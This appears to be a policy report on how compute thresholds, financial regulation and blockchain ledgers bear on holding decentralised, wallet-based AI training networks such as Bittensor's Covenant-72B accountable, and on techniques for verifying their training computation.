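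All the runs with a known compute total are too small for California's law to cover, and knowing every contributor's legal name would not change that. At Covenant-72B's average speed, a network would need almost five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, and 47 years to reach 10²⁶, California's threshold. Larger networks could get there much sooner. A run with 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B would pass the European threshold, and that increase is about one year's growth at the pace before 2026.

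Every run in the table was organised by a company or a few named people whom regulators could contact, so none escapes a duty for lack of someone responsible. A gap would appear if a pseudonymous subnet owner organised a run above a threshold and released the model without a company's name on it. Bittensor's rules already allow such a person to own a subnet, so the remaining obstacle is getting enough computing power.

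California may soon make size less important. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during and after training. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement, also proposes letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Only the legislature can enact these proposals. If it does, the law could cover small networks for the first time, and the difficulty of finding someone to hold responsible would become a practical problem. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network might have nobody whom officials could order to stop. Even an order to a known organiser might not work for long, given how quickly other people rebuilt Subnet 3 after Covenant AI left.

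### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Compute thresholds can also miss models that advance the frontier, even when no wallets are involved. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes the training that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter.

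Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under California's definition, although they are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded it. But a developer that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for each of its models could match much of Anthropic's range and have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

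The European rules are better suited to this. Their threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or impact and change the thresholds itself as algorithms improve. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

Kaplan's disclosure makes the frontier look somewhat closer for training networks. Epoch AI had compared decentralised runs with models that took about a thousand times as much compute, whereas a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations took about 210 times as much as Covenant-72B. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, however, a network of 10,000 participants needs six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result, so a network's run of 10²⁶ operations would match a data-centre run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵. To match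 such a model, the network would also need Anthropic's training methods, which are largely secret. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed by developers who have them, but published runs suggest that the networks mostly lack these algorithms.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and update the thresholds and add other measures over time. Kaplan's figures strengthen the case for the other measures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours testing what finished models can do and how well they evade monitoring, and giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal processes. Evaluators could test an openly released network model without knowing who trained it, but they could not inspect the training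 process in the same way, because there may be no office to visit and each contributor sees only its own machine.

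## How courts and financial regulators have treated wallet-based networks

Financial regulators had to deal with pseudonymous wallets before AI regulators did. Anti-money-laundering laws require businesses to check who their customers are, but cryptocurrency networks often appear to have no business acting as an intermediary. So regulators and courts have had to work out who is responsible when software on a blockchain moves people's money.

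### Who transmits money

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, issued guidance in May 2019 on which cryptocurrency businesses are money transmitters. A money transmitter accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, and passes it on to another person or place. It must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. The guidance explains how FinCEN interprets existing regulations.

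FinCEN treats someone who takes in customers' coins and sends them on in disguised form as a money transmitter, but not someone who only publishes software for hiding the origin of coins. Coin Center, an American group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, had long argued for this distinction. Applications that run on a blockchain get no special treatment. According to Katten's *FinCEN Publishes Guidance Pertaining to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies*, if such an application accepts and transmits value, then the application, its owner-operator or both must register. In practice, the duty falls on the owner-operator, if there is one, because a program can't register itself.

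The guidance also discusses mining pools, the financial arrangement most similar to a training network. Members of a pool combine their computers to earn cryptocurrency, and an organiser divides the proceeds. FinCEN does not treat these payouts as money transmission because they are integral to the service the pool provides. The organiser must register only if it also holds coins for members. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists pools that host wallets among the businesses that generally must register.

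A coordinator that pays contributors for training a model looks much like the organiser of a pool. On Bittensor, rewards go to keys that the contributors hold, so by this reasoning nobody would have to register merely for running a subnet. A coordinator that kept contributors' earnings in its own accounts until they asked to withdraw them would have a weaker case for not registering.

### The test of control

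The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, which its members write into national law. The standards cover businesses that exchange, transfer or hold virtual assets for other people, or that provide financial services connected with issuing them. FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021) extended the standards to people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a decentralised service, but not to the program itself. According to The Block's *Financial Action Task Force releases finalized crypto guidance*, FATF suggested checking whether anyone profits from the service or can change its settings, and told countries to ignore what a service calls itself.

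FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (July 2026) lists the powers that a controller may have, including directing how the service distributes fees and rewards, upgrading or pausing the software, managing shared funds, choosing who may take part, and appointing the people who hold the administrative keys. The report is not binding, and countries can set their own criteria.

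Training networks have close equivalents of most of these powers. Three people manage the account that approves Bittensor's upgrades. Validators with large stakes decide which contributors earn anything, and Nous Research chose who could join Psyche's test network. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, pointed out that FATF's 2021 guidance did not cover those who "merely provide ancillary infrastructure", for example by checking signatures. A training validator does considerably more, because its scores determine who gets the money.

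Token holders who only benefit from a rising price are not controllers, because FATF excludes returns that are spread widely among people without influence. Very large holders are harder to classify. When Covenant AI accused Jacob Steeves of suspending its subnets' funding, he said he had only sold tokens, as anyone could. Under FATF's test, a supervisor would ask whether sales on that scale let him materially influence how the network distributed its rewards.

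FATF sorts services into three groups. Countries should always regulate services whose controllers can be identified. The standards also apply in principle to services whose controllers can't be identified, but if officials can't enforce the rules, FATF advises them to treat the service as unregulated and reduce the risk in other ways. The standards don't cover services that nobody controls. A Bittensor subnet whose owner is known only by a coldkey would belong in the second group, for which FATF has no real solution.

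Few countries have applied the test of control. Of the 142 that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 26 had assessed the risks of decentralised finance, and 132 had not identified any service in their territory that the standards covered. Four had introduced licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered such a service. AI regulators can therefore borrow a well-developed test from finance, but financial regulators have very little experience of using it for routine supervision.

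### Tornado Cash and software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum. Users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a fresh address, using a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen coins through it. The listing included wallet addresses and the website's address, and it barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains.

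Six Tornado Cash users sued, lost in the district court and appealed. They argued that the law only let OFAC block "property" and that Tornado Cash's core smart contracts were not property. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. The developers had irrevocably given up the ability to change these contracts, and nobody could control them or stop others from using them, so they did not qualify as property.

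OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and in April the district court declared the listing unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it. The Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the ruling probably doesn't help networks whose organisers have kept some control over the service.

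This would exclude every training network described so far. Training runs need constant attention, as Templar's developers found when they had to repair their subnet after an attack, whereas a mixer can run unchanged for years because it does one simple thing. Even if someone deployed a training contract that nobody could alter, people would still have to operate the validators.

The ruling also didn't protect the people who had built Tornado Cash. In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of its founders, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Before the trial they dropped the allegation that he had failed to register with FinCEN and relied instead on a part of the same law that forbids transmitting money known to come from crime. They argued that Storm and his partners ran a business, including the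 website through which most people used the mixer, and profited from it while knowing who some of the users were. His lawyers replied that he had written software and had no control over the pools.

On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to run an unlicensed business, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on the other two charges. Storm then asked the judge to acquit him despite the verdict, and the conviction stands unless a court has since done so. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't establish how much control a developer must have to be liable, but it shows that a developer can be convicted over a service whose core nobody could alter. An organiser who operates a training run's website and a leading validator is at least as involved in the run as Storm was in his service, although no comparable crime applies to training a model.

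### Ooki DAO and the liability of voters

Some networks hand control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens. In August 2021, the company bZeroX transferred control of its software for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices to a DAO. Its founders suggested to users that the change would put the project beyond the reach of regulators. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

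The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) disagreed. In September 2022 it fined the company and its two founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO in a federal court in California, alleging that the DAO offered illegal trading and did not check its customers' identities. The court first had to decide whether anyone could sue a group with no legal form, officers or address. It held that the DAO was an unincorporated association under Californian law. It let the CFTC deliver the court papers through the website's help chat and a discussion forum, and also required it to serve the founders, who held tokens.

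Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. The judgment is final, but it is weaker authority than a ruling in a contested case.

The penalty was against the DAO as a whole, which leaves open whether individual token holders are liable. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC took the view that token holders who voted became members of the association and were personally liable for its debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. She saw no basis in the commodities law for this definition and thought it would punish people for taking part in governance.

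The Ooki DAO case would help a California prosecutor show that a training network with no legal form can still be a "person" under the state's AI law. But Ooki DAO's members voted on what the service should do, while contributors to a Bittensor subnet usually don't vote on anything. They run the software, follow the scores and collect their rewards, so they would not be members under the CFTC's reasoning. Token holders who voted to commission a model would be much more exposed to liability.

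### The "decentralised" label in Britain

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has reached a similar position without a court case. From 25 October 2027, anyone who runs a cryptocurrency trading platform, holds coins for customers or carries on several related activities as a business in the UK will need FCA authorisation. Operating without it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. *CP26/13* (2026), the FCA's April consultation paper, warned that smart contracts and "some elements of decentralisation" do not put a service outside the rules. The test is whether an identifiable person carries on the activity, and the FCA would consider who maintains the service, sets its key parameters and earns fees from it. "Person" here includes unincorporated associations, so the question the Ooki court had to answer would not arise in the same way.

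Linklaters' *UK FCA Drafts Cryptoasset Perimeter Guidance* reports that the FCA would still not require a licence for truly decentralised activities, deciding case by case which ones qualify. Partly decentralised services are not exempt. An earlier FCA proposal would have held them to the same requirements as ordinary cryptocurrency companies, according to Freshfields' *Unpacking the FCA's Proposed Exemption for Truly Decentralised DeFi Projects*.

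The industry mostly accepts the principle but disputes where the line should be. In its response to the April paper, the trade body CryptoUK (2026) welcomed the statement about decentralised technology but asked for examples of how the FCA would assess control. The British Blockchain Association (2026) wanted a closed test based on who has discretion over the risks to consumers. It also asked the FCA to state that receiving validator rewards is not in itself a "commercial benefit". This matters to training networks, where such rewards may be a validator's only income.

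The FCA published its final guidance on 16 September 2026, after receiving 78 responses. It said in *PS26/18* (2026) that it would consult again once the government had amended the underlying regulations, and it later did so in CP26/36. CryptoUK replied on 18 November, asking the FCA to confirm that writing software, auditing its security and voting on governance are not regulated activities on their own. It also objected to draft wording that could bring a service under British rules because some of its developers or voters are in the UK, according to Basis Desk's *CryptoUK Responds to FCA CP26/36 Guidance* (2026), an AI-generated news report. The FCA aims to publish the resulting guidance in early 2027, so these points were still open in December 2026.

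Arranging staking is one of the newly regulated activities. In staking, people put up their tokens to support a blockchain and earn a share of the rewards. Bittensor's token holders similarly place stake on validators. Whether a British company needs authorisation to arrange this may depend on whether "staking" includes backing someone who scores training work rather than confirms transactions.

### If a network pays a listed address

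US sanctions apply to every American person and company, not just the businesses covered by money-laundering rules. OFAC publishes a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze, and since 2018 it has added wallet addresses to some entries. A coordinator can compare a contributor's address with the list in a fraction of a second.

Checking a wallet address against those OFAC publishes can help identify a sanctioned person, but it can't rule one out. OFAC warns that its list of addresses is incomplete, and a sanctioned person can create a new address for free. The sanctions apply to that person whichever address they use. Sanctions on whole countries such as Iran and North Korea also restrict dealings with people there who are not on any list.

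If a listed person joins an American company's training run and the company discovers this before paying, it must hold the money and report it to OFAC within ten business days. If it has already paid, OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the company didn't know who the contributor was. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations are crimes. Bittensor distributes rewards every 72 minutes by default, so a single contributor could receive about 1,600 payments in an 81-day run, and OFAC could count each as a separate violation.

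Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. In 2021, the payment company BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 over 2,102 transactions, worth about $129,000, in which people in Iran, North Korea and other sanctioned places had bought from merchants in the US and elsewhere. BitPay had screened the merchants, who were its direct customers. It also had many of the buyers' IP addresses but hadn't used them to check where the buyers were. Miners on Bittensor usually publish their IP addresses on the chain, so a coordinator there would struggle to argue that it had no information about contributors' locations.

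US sanctions orders typically forbid Americans to provide services to a listed person or receive services from one. Accepting a pseudo-gradient from a listed person, or sending back the updated model, could therefore be a violation even if the contributor is not paid. This makes sanctions law a better fit for training networks than any other financial law discussed here.

It is less clear who would be liable on Bittensor, where the chain pays contributors automatically. An American validator could stop scoring a listed hotkey, and OFAC might well regard continued scoring as a service to its owner. *Van Loon* would be a weak defence, since the court decided whether software can be property, not what people may do with it.

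OFAC has shown some tolerance for transactions that people can't prevent. After it listed Tornado Cash, someone used the mixer to send small amounts to the wallets of celebrities, who had no way to refuse them. OFAC said its rules technically applied to these recipients but it would not prioritize enforcement against them. A coordinator could likewise argue that it couldn't prevent a stranger from registering, but that argument wouldn't hold for long if the stranger kept earning rewards.

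### Identity checks at the exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges carry out most identity checks. An exchange that swaps coins for dollars has a company, a bank account and usually a licence, so officials can find it. It must verify its customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. When it sends coins to another exchange, it generally must also send the names of the sender and recipient if the amount exceeds a set threshold.

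FATF calls such businesses "regulatory access points" and relies on them wherever it can't find a controller. Exchanges and banks that deal with an unregulated service are supposed to assess the risk and, if necessary, do their own checks on the people behind the transactions. In October 2026, the FCA similarly proposed that regulated firms using decentralised services should reconsider the activity if they can't manage its risks, according to *When DeFi fails, who remains accountable?* in the newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026). The proposal creates no new licence for the decentralised services themselves.

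Training networks depend on exchanges in much the same way. Newcomers to Bittensor often need to buy TAO, and contributors who rent out their chips need ordinary money to pay their bills. An exchange may therefore know a contributor's name and the address it sent TAO to or received earnings from. The evidence on tracing bears on how often investigators can use such records to identify a person.

Contributors can avoid exchanges when they join by getting TAO from a friend or, where a subnet allows it, by using proof of work. They can keep their rewards in TAO or sell them to an unlicensed broker, which FATF says professional money launderers do. FATF expects exchanges to become less useful for enforcement as more people spend cryptocurrency directly without converting it into dollars. Contributors whose hardware is already paid for can most easily put off selling their rewards.

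Some contributors may not want the money. Exchanges are a good place to look for thieves because a thief has to turn stolen coins into something useful. But a company that joins a training run to get a copy of the model has what it wants as soon as it downloads the weights. It could leave its rewards untouched for years without sending them to an exchange.

### Computation is not a transfer of value

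Apart from sanctions, the financial laws apply only to certain activities, and training a model isn't one of them. A pseudo-gradient is not money or a substitute for it, and none of the five activities in FATF's standards involves computation. Officials can use FATF's control test to identify who is responsible for a service, but only after establishing that the service is financial. Nous Research controlled admission to Psyche's test network, but that alone would not have made it a financial business. An AI regulator could borrow the control test, but would need a separate law to set out the duties of whoever controls a training run.

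Exchanges collect records to help officials investigate money laundering and other crimes. Earning tokens by training a model is legal, so an exchange would have no particular reason to report it as suspicious. To get the name behind a hotkey, an AI regulator would need either its own legal power to demand it or evidence of an offence that existing powers cover.

The remedies also work less well against unreported training than against theft. Authorities and companies can sometimes freeze stolen coins before the thief moves them. After hackers took about $292 million from the KelpDAO service in April 2026, about a quarter of it, some $75 million, was frozen, according to FATF. A regulator who discovers an unreported training run can perhaps freeze the contributors' rewards, but every contributor on a network like Subnet 3 already has a complete copy of the model.

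## What a network's ledger records about a training run

Anyone can read a training network's ledger without a court order or the organiser's cooperation. On Bittensor, the ledger contains a few numbers about each contributor and a pointer to the contributor's work. The work itself is in ordinary cloud storage, where the contributor can delete it.

### One round of Covenant-72B

A round of Covenant-72B took about 21 minutes. The organisers had divided the training text into pieces, which contributors downloaded in advance. Lidin and colleagues explain that the Gauntlet scoring system picks each contributor's portion from a seed number, the contributor's ID and the round number. Anyone with the code and the seed can therefore work out later which text a contributor was supposed to use. The portions in Covenant-72B could overlap, so two contributors may have had some of the same text.

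Each contributor then ran 30 training steps on its own chips. Nobody else observed this stage, and it left nothing on the chain. The contributor's software then compressed the resulting pseudo-gradient. From each block of 4,096 values it kept 64, using 2 bits for a value and 12 for its position. For 72 billion parameters that comes to

7.2 × 10¹⁰ × (64 / 4,096) × 14 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 2 gigabytes. The contributor uploaded this file to its own storage bucket at Cloudflare. Gauntlet sets a short window for uploads at the end of each round, and validators ignore anything that arrives too early or too late.

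The validator first ran quick checks on whether each contributor's file was on time and in the right format, and whether the contributor's copy of the model had drifted from everyone else's. For a few contributors chosen at random, it also measured how much the submission reduced the model's error, which should fall more on the assigned text than on random text. It used these measurements to update the running ratings that set each contributor's share of the rewards.

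The validator wrote these shares to the chain. Bittensor combined the figures from different validators, giving more weight to those with more stake, and paid the contributors in tokens every 72 minutes. One payment therefore covered three or four rounds of Covenant-72B. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run of 2025, a round took only 84 seconds, according to Bittensor's *τemplar*, so one payment covered about 51. (At that pace, the 20,000 rounds would have taken 19 days.)

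The lasting record is a table of the subnet's participants. Bittensor's *The Subnet Metagraph* lists its columns, including each participant's hotkey, coldkey and network address, the scores from validators, and the block of the last update. Contributors also posted the location of their storage bucket and a key for reading it. The training text, pseudo-gradients, error measurements and model stayed off-chain.

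### How long the record lasts

Most computers on the Bittensor network don't keep the full history. Bittensor's *Subtensor Node Basics* recommends an archive node, which stores every block since the first, for anything more than 300 blocks (one hour) old. But anyone can run an archive node and use a few lines of code to retrieve a subnet's table of participants as it stood at any past block. Altering an old entry would be very hard, because each block contains a hash of the one before it and every archive node has its own copy of the chain.

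The storage buckets are much less durable than the chain. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, promised "transparent, time-stamped records of contributions". This was true while the files existed. A contributor who took part in all of the run's roughly 5,500 rounds would have uploaded about 11 terabytes, and all the submissions together came to about 260 terabytes. The contributors owned these buckets and had little reason to keep the files once they had received their rewards. If they deleted the files, the chain still records the buckets' addresses, but the buckets are empty.

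They could also have replaced a file. A hash on the chain would expose this, because changing even one bit of the file changes its hash. Lidin and colleagues don't describe the chain storing a hash, although 32-byte hashes of every submission to Covenant-72B would have taken up only about 4 megabytes. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a network in which contributors commit to their work on a blockchain before revealing it. Kim and Park have tested this part of the software but not deployed it on a public main network.

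A permanent entry can also be false. The chain preserves which key signed it and when, but the signer may have been mistaken or lying. Validators, for instance, can save work by copying each other's scores. Without a countermeasure, the ledger may contain signed scores from a validator that never opened the contributor's file. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes one that encrypts new scores and reveals them automatically after a delay, when they should be too old to be worth copying.

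Contributors can also earn rewards without working. Some Templar miners did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. Gauntlet reduces a contributor's score by a quarter for each failed check, so a contributor who fails four in a row still has 32% of their earlier score. In the 2025 run, the validator also tested only five contributors per round while the network merged 15 contributions, so at least ten went into the model each round based on earlier tests.

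### From a key to a person and a machine

To find out who trained a model, an investigator has to connect a key to a person, the key to a machine, the machine to a computation, and the computation to the finished model. The ledger's most reliable information is about the keys, but it doesn't contain their owners' names.

The ledger shows which hotkeys share a coldkey. Hotkeys that do almost certainly belong to the same person or organisation. A contributor can try to hide this by creating a separate coldkey for each hotkey, and an investigator then has to look for connections in how those coldkeys received and spent money. Studies of other blockchains have measured how often such tracing succeeds.

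The ledger could also give a better count of keys for Covenant-72B than the published one. Lidin and colleagues based their figure of at least 70 on UIDs. An archive node can supply the hotkey and coldkey behind each UID at every block, so somebody could repeat the count with those keys.

The ledger provides weaker evidence about machines. The network address in the table is whatever the contributor entered, and it may belong to a rented server that only relays messages. On many subnets, a false address would soon cause trouble because validators need the correct one to reach the miner. But Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their work through storage buckets and didn't need to connect to one another, so a false address might not have interrupted their training or pay.

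Nothing on the chain identifies the chips. A high score could equally come from eight B200s, sixteen older chips or a well-tuned program. Cloudflare may have a record of the IP addresses that uploaded the files. Those are better evidence of where a machine was, but the logs are private and Cloudflare may delete them.

### The ledger beside a cloud company's records

A contributor who rents a server leaves a second set of records with the cloud company. They cover many of the things that are missing from the ledger:

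| | Bittensor's ledger | Cloud company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hotkey and coldkey, without a name | Name or company on the account, though perhaps unverified |
| Billing | Every token payment to the contributor | What the customer paid, and usually the card or bank account |
| Chip-hours | None | Type and number of chips, and how long the customer rented them |
| Location | An address that the contributor entered | The data centre, plus the IP addresses from which the customer logged in |
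| Workload | The subnet, and validators' scores | Usually only outward signs, such as network traffic and power use |
| Coverage | All registered keys on the subnet | The company's own customers |
| Access | Anyone | The company, and officials with legal powers |
| Retention | As long as someone runs an archive node | Depends on the company and the law; at least five years in India |

The cloud company's records are clearly better for measuring a run against a compute threshold, because the company bills by the chip-hour. But they cover only that company's part of the run, while the ledger covers the whole subnet, including people who own their machines and have no cloud account.

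The two sets of records are most useful together. If a hotkey started earning an hour after a customer rented eight B200s and stopped on the day the rental ended, the hotkey probably belongs to that customer. An investigator would need several such matches to be confident, because many contributors may join and leave on the same days.

### What outsiders have reconstructed

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) used Bittensor's ledger to study money rather than model training. They collected 6,664,830 daily records of each wallet's stake, rewards and performance scores on all 64 active subnets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The data came from Taostats, a company that publishes Bittensor statistics, and included 121,567 wallets, of which 106,839 had been miners and 37,642 had been validators. About 23,000 must therefore have been both, which is possible because a wallet can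 have different roles on different subnets.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

Bittensor calculates the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and reduces any that are far from it. This protects against dishonest validators who hold a minority of the stake, but a few wallets that hold most of the stake can permanently record a false ranking on the ledger.

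Lui and Sun also tested whether better work earned more. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.5 to 0.8, but between performance and reward it was only 0.1 to 0.3. They concluded that stake overwhelmingly determined rewards. The figures don't quite establish this, because miners who earn a lot and leave their tokens staked will end up with large stakes. They also measured performance with a "trust" score, which reflects how far validators agree about a miner and can differ from the quality of its work. Either way, payments are a poor measure of how much useful work somebody did.

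Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. They counted wallets rather than people, so concentration among people could be higher than they measured if rich participants split their tokens between wallets, or lower if a validator's stake came from many small backers. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets, seven months before Covenant-72B began.

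The dispute between Covenant AI and Jacob Steeves is a smaller example of what outsiders can and can't verify. The chain records token sales and emissions, so anyone can check their size and timing. Outsiders can't use the ledger to determine Steeves's motives or to check Covenant AI's further charge, reported by The Block, that he restricted its moderation rights.

### From a machine to a computation

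Gauntlet's score measures how useful a submission was, not how much computation went into it or whether the contributor followed the standard training script. Lidin and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted contributors to find their own improvements.

Rewards are an even worse guide to computation, because Gauntlet's formula widens the differences between scores. Three contributors with scores of 1, 2 and 3 split the reward in the ratio 0:1:4, although the lowest scorer may have run its chips for the whole round.

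The organisers therefore had to estimate the amount of training text from outside. According to Covenant AI, they multiplied the number of active miners by the expected amount of text per miner and corrected for failed uploads. When they noticed that miners had become faster, they shortened the training window, which brought the actual amount back towards the expected one. The method is sensible, but its result depends on the organisers' assumptions and can't be read from the ledger.

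Researchers have proposed several ways to verify the computation itself, the simplest of which is to repeat some of it. In Jia, Yaghini and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier re-runs selected steps to see if they lead from one copy to the next. The verifier picks the steps that changed the model most, because genuine changes tend to be small and a forged one should stand out. Tiny rounding differences build up with every step, so the verifier can't expect a perfect match over long stretches. A statistical test on the first copy checks that training started from random numbers and not from somebody else's model.

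Proof-of-learning takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but it doesn't give a firm guarantee. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on it, and think it may be suitable only for low-value tasks.

In a fuller version, the trainer hands over a transcript with the data, code and intermediate models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a data centre trusted by both sides re-run parts of it, which would verify practically all properties of the run. Chips could occasionally save a signed hash of their memory to confirm that the transcript matches the training that took place, a technique the paper estimates is one to five years away. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit to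 its evidence at once and reveal randomly chosen parts when challenged, with taps on the network cables and physical monitoring as further safeguards.

These plans assume a known data centre that inspectors can visit. In a wallet-based run, the transcript would be split into dozens of pieces, and each contributor would have to keep its own. The validator's files would not be enough, because they contain only one result for every 30 steps.

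A verifier can also test whether a model has memorised the text it was supposed to have just seen. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on a similar effect and takes very little compute. But traces of the declared text don't rule out other, undeclared text, as Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses*. A Covenant-72B contributor could have trained on the assigned text and then on something else, and would have passed the test as long as the extra text didn't hide the effect of the assigned text.

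#### Verde

Gensyn's Verde has two or more trainers do the same work independently. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee compares hashes of their saved models to find the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and rules against whoever got it wrong.

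This works only if honest machines get exactly the same answer, so Gensyn wrote software that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. It slowed the training of a one-billion-parameter model by about 60% on an Nvidia A100. With two trainers, the total cost is then

2 × 1.6 = 3.2

times that of ordinary training. If the slowdown were the same for Covenant-72B, Verde would have raised the estimated rental cost of the places that counted from $1.6 million to about $5 million.

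Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one trainer is honest. That condition is harder to meet when trainers register with wallet addresses, because one person can register as both trainers and submit the same false result twice. A network would have to choose trainers randomly from a large pool, and even then someone with many addresses might occasionally be chosen as both.

Verde also conflicts with Gauntlet's purpose, because it requires every trainer to run an identical program, whereas Gauntlet rewards contributors for changing theirs. A network that adopted Verde would have a much better record of the computation, but contributors could no longer compete to improve it. Arun and colleagues suggest that a smart contract could act as the referee, which would put the outcome of each dispute on the ledger, but they leave this as a possible application.

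#### Mathematical proofs and training witnesses

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for an honest second trainer. It lets someone prove that they ran a program correctly without revealing the data, and anyone can check it quickly. But Arun and colleagues put the overhead of producing one at 10,000 times the original computation or more. A single training step for a model with 125 million parameters took about 15 minutes to prove. At an overhead of 10,000 times, proving all of Covenant-72B's training on the hardware that trained it would take some 2,200 years.

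Research since then has focused on more manageable problems. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, which usually involves much less training. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes proving training as substantially harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer.

Liu and Sharma published a cheaper approach in September 2026. Their software makes a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every training step, along with a hash of the data, and adds them to a signed chain of records. It also replays some steps at random. If it replays 1% of them, the chance that 300 false steps all escape replay is

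0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

On a model with two billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use. That makes it far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantee is weaker. The fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or modify it unnoticed. This assumption is much harder to rely on when a contributor has full control of the machine and a financial reason to cheat.

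They also tested the method on single-trainer runs up to one thirty-sixth the size of Covenant-72B. A network could in principle collect a separate record of each contributor's 30 steps per round, but it would then need to connect those records to the merged model.

#### Checking generated text

Prime Intellect's TOPLOC addresses the narrower problem of checking that contributors used the right model to generate text. The contributor stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a verifier repeats the calculations and checks them against the fingerprint. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to save the values directly. The method allows for small differences between types of chip, so contributors don't need Gensyn's special software. Checking is also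 much faster than generating the text.

TOPLOC can't verify the steps that change a model, but it is still useful for reinforcement learning. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a check of this kind could cover the stage where the model generates attempts at problems, which took about 80% of the compute.

Covenant AI took a similar route with its later reinforcement-learning system. Covenant AI's *grail-v0* explains that miners upload proofs with their generated text, and validators check that each sample came from the correct version of the model. Validators then score miners on throughput and reliability. Scores on that network should therefore be a considerably better measure of the amount of computation than Gauntlet's are.

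### From the computation to the finished model

During training, the validator with the most stake kept the official copies of Covenant-72B, which the chain doesn't store. Covenant AI published several of these copies on Hugging Face. They show how the model developed, but the change from one to the next combines the work of everyone whose contributions the network merged in between.

With the contributors' files, an investigator could separate that work. In each round, the network averaged the pseudo-gradients and subtracted the result from the model. Leaving aside the adjustments that stop any contributor from dominating, the final model is

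θ_final = θ_start − Σ αₜ Δₜ,

where Δₜ is the average in round t and αₜ is a step size, which was 1 for most of the run and 0.65 towards the end. Someone with the starting model, the lists of merged contributions and all the files could rebuild Covenant-72B by adding them up, without doing any training. If the result matched the published model apart from rounding, this would be strong evidence of which hotkeys' files went into it, and how much each changed it.

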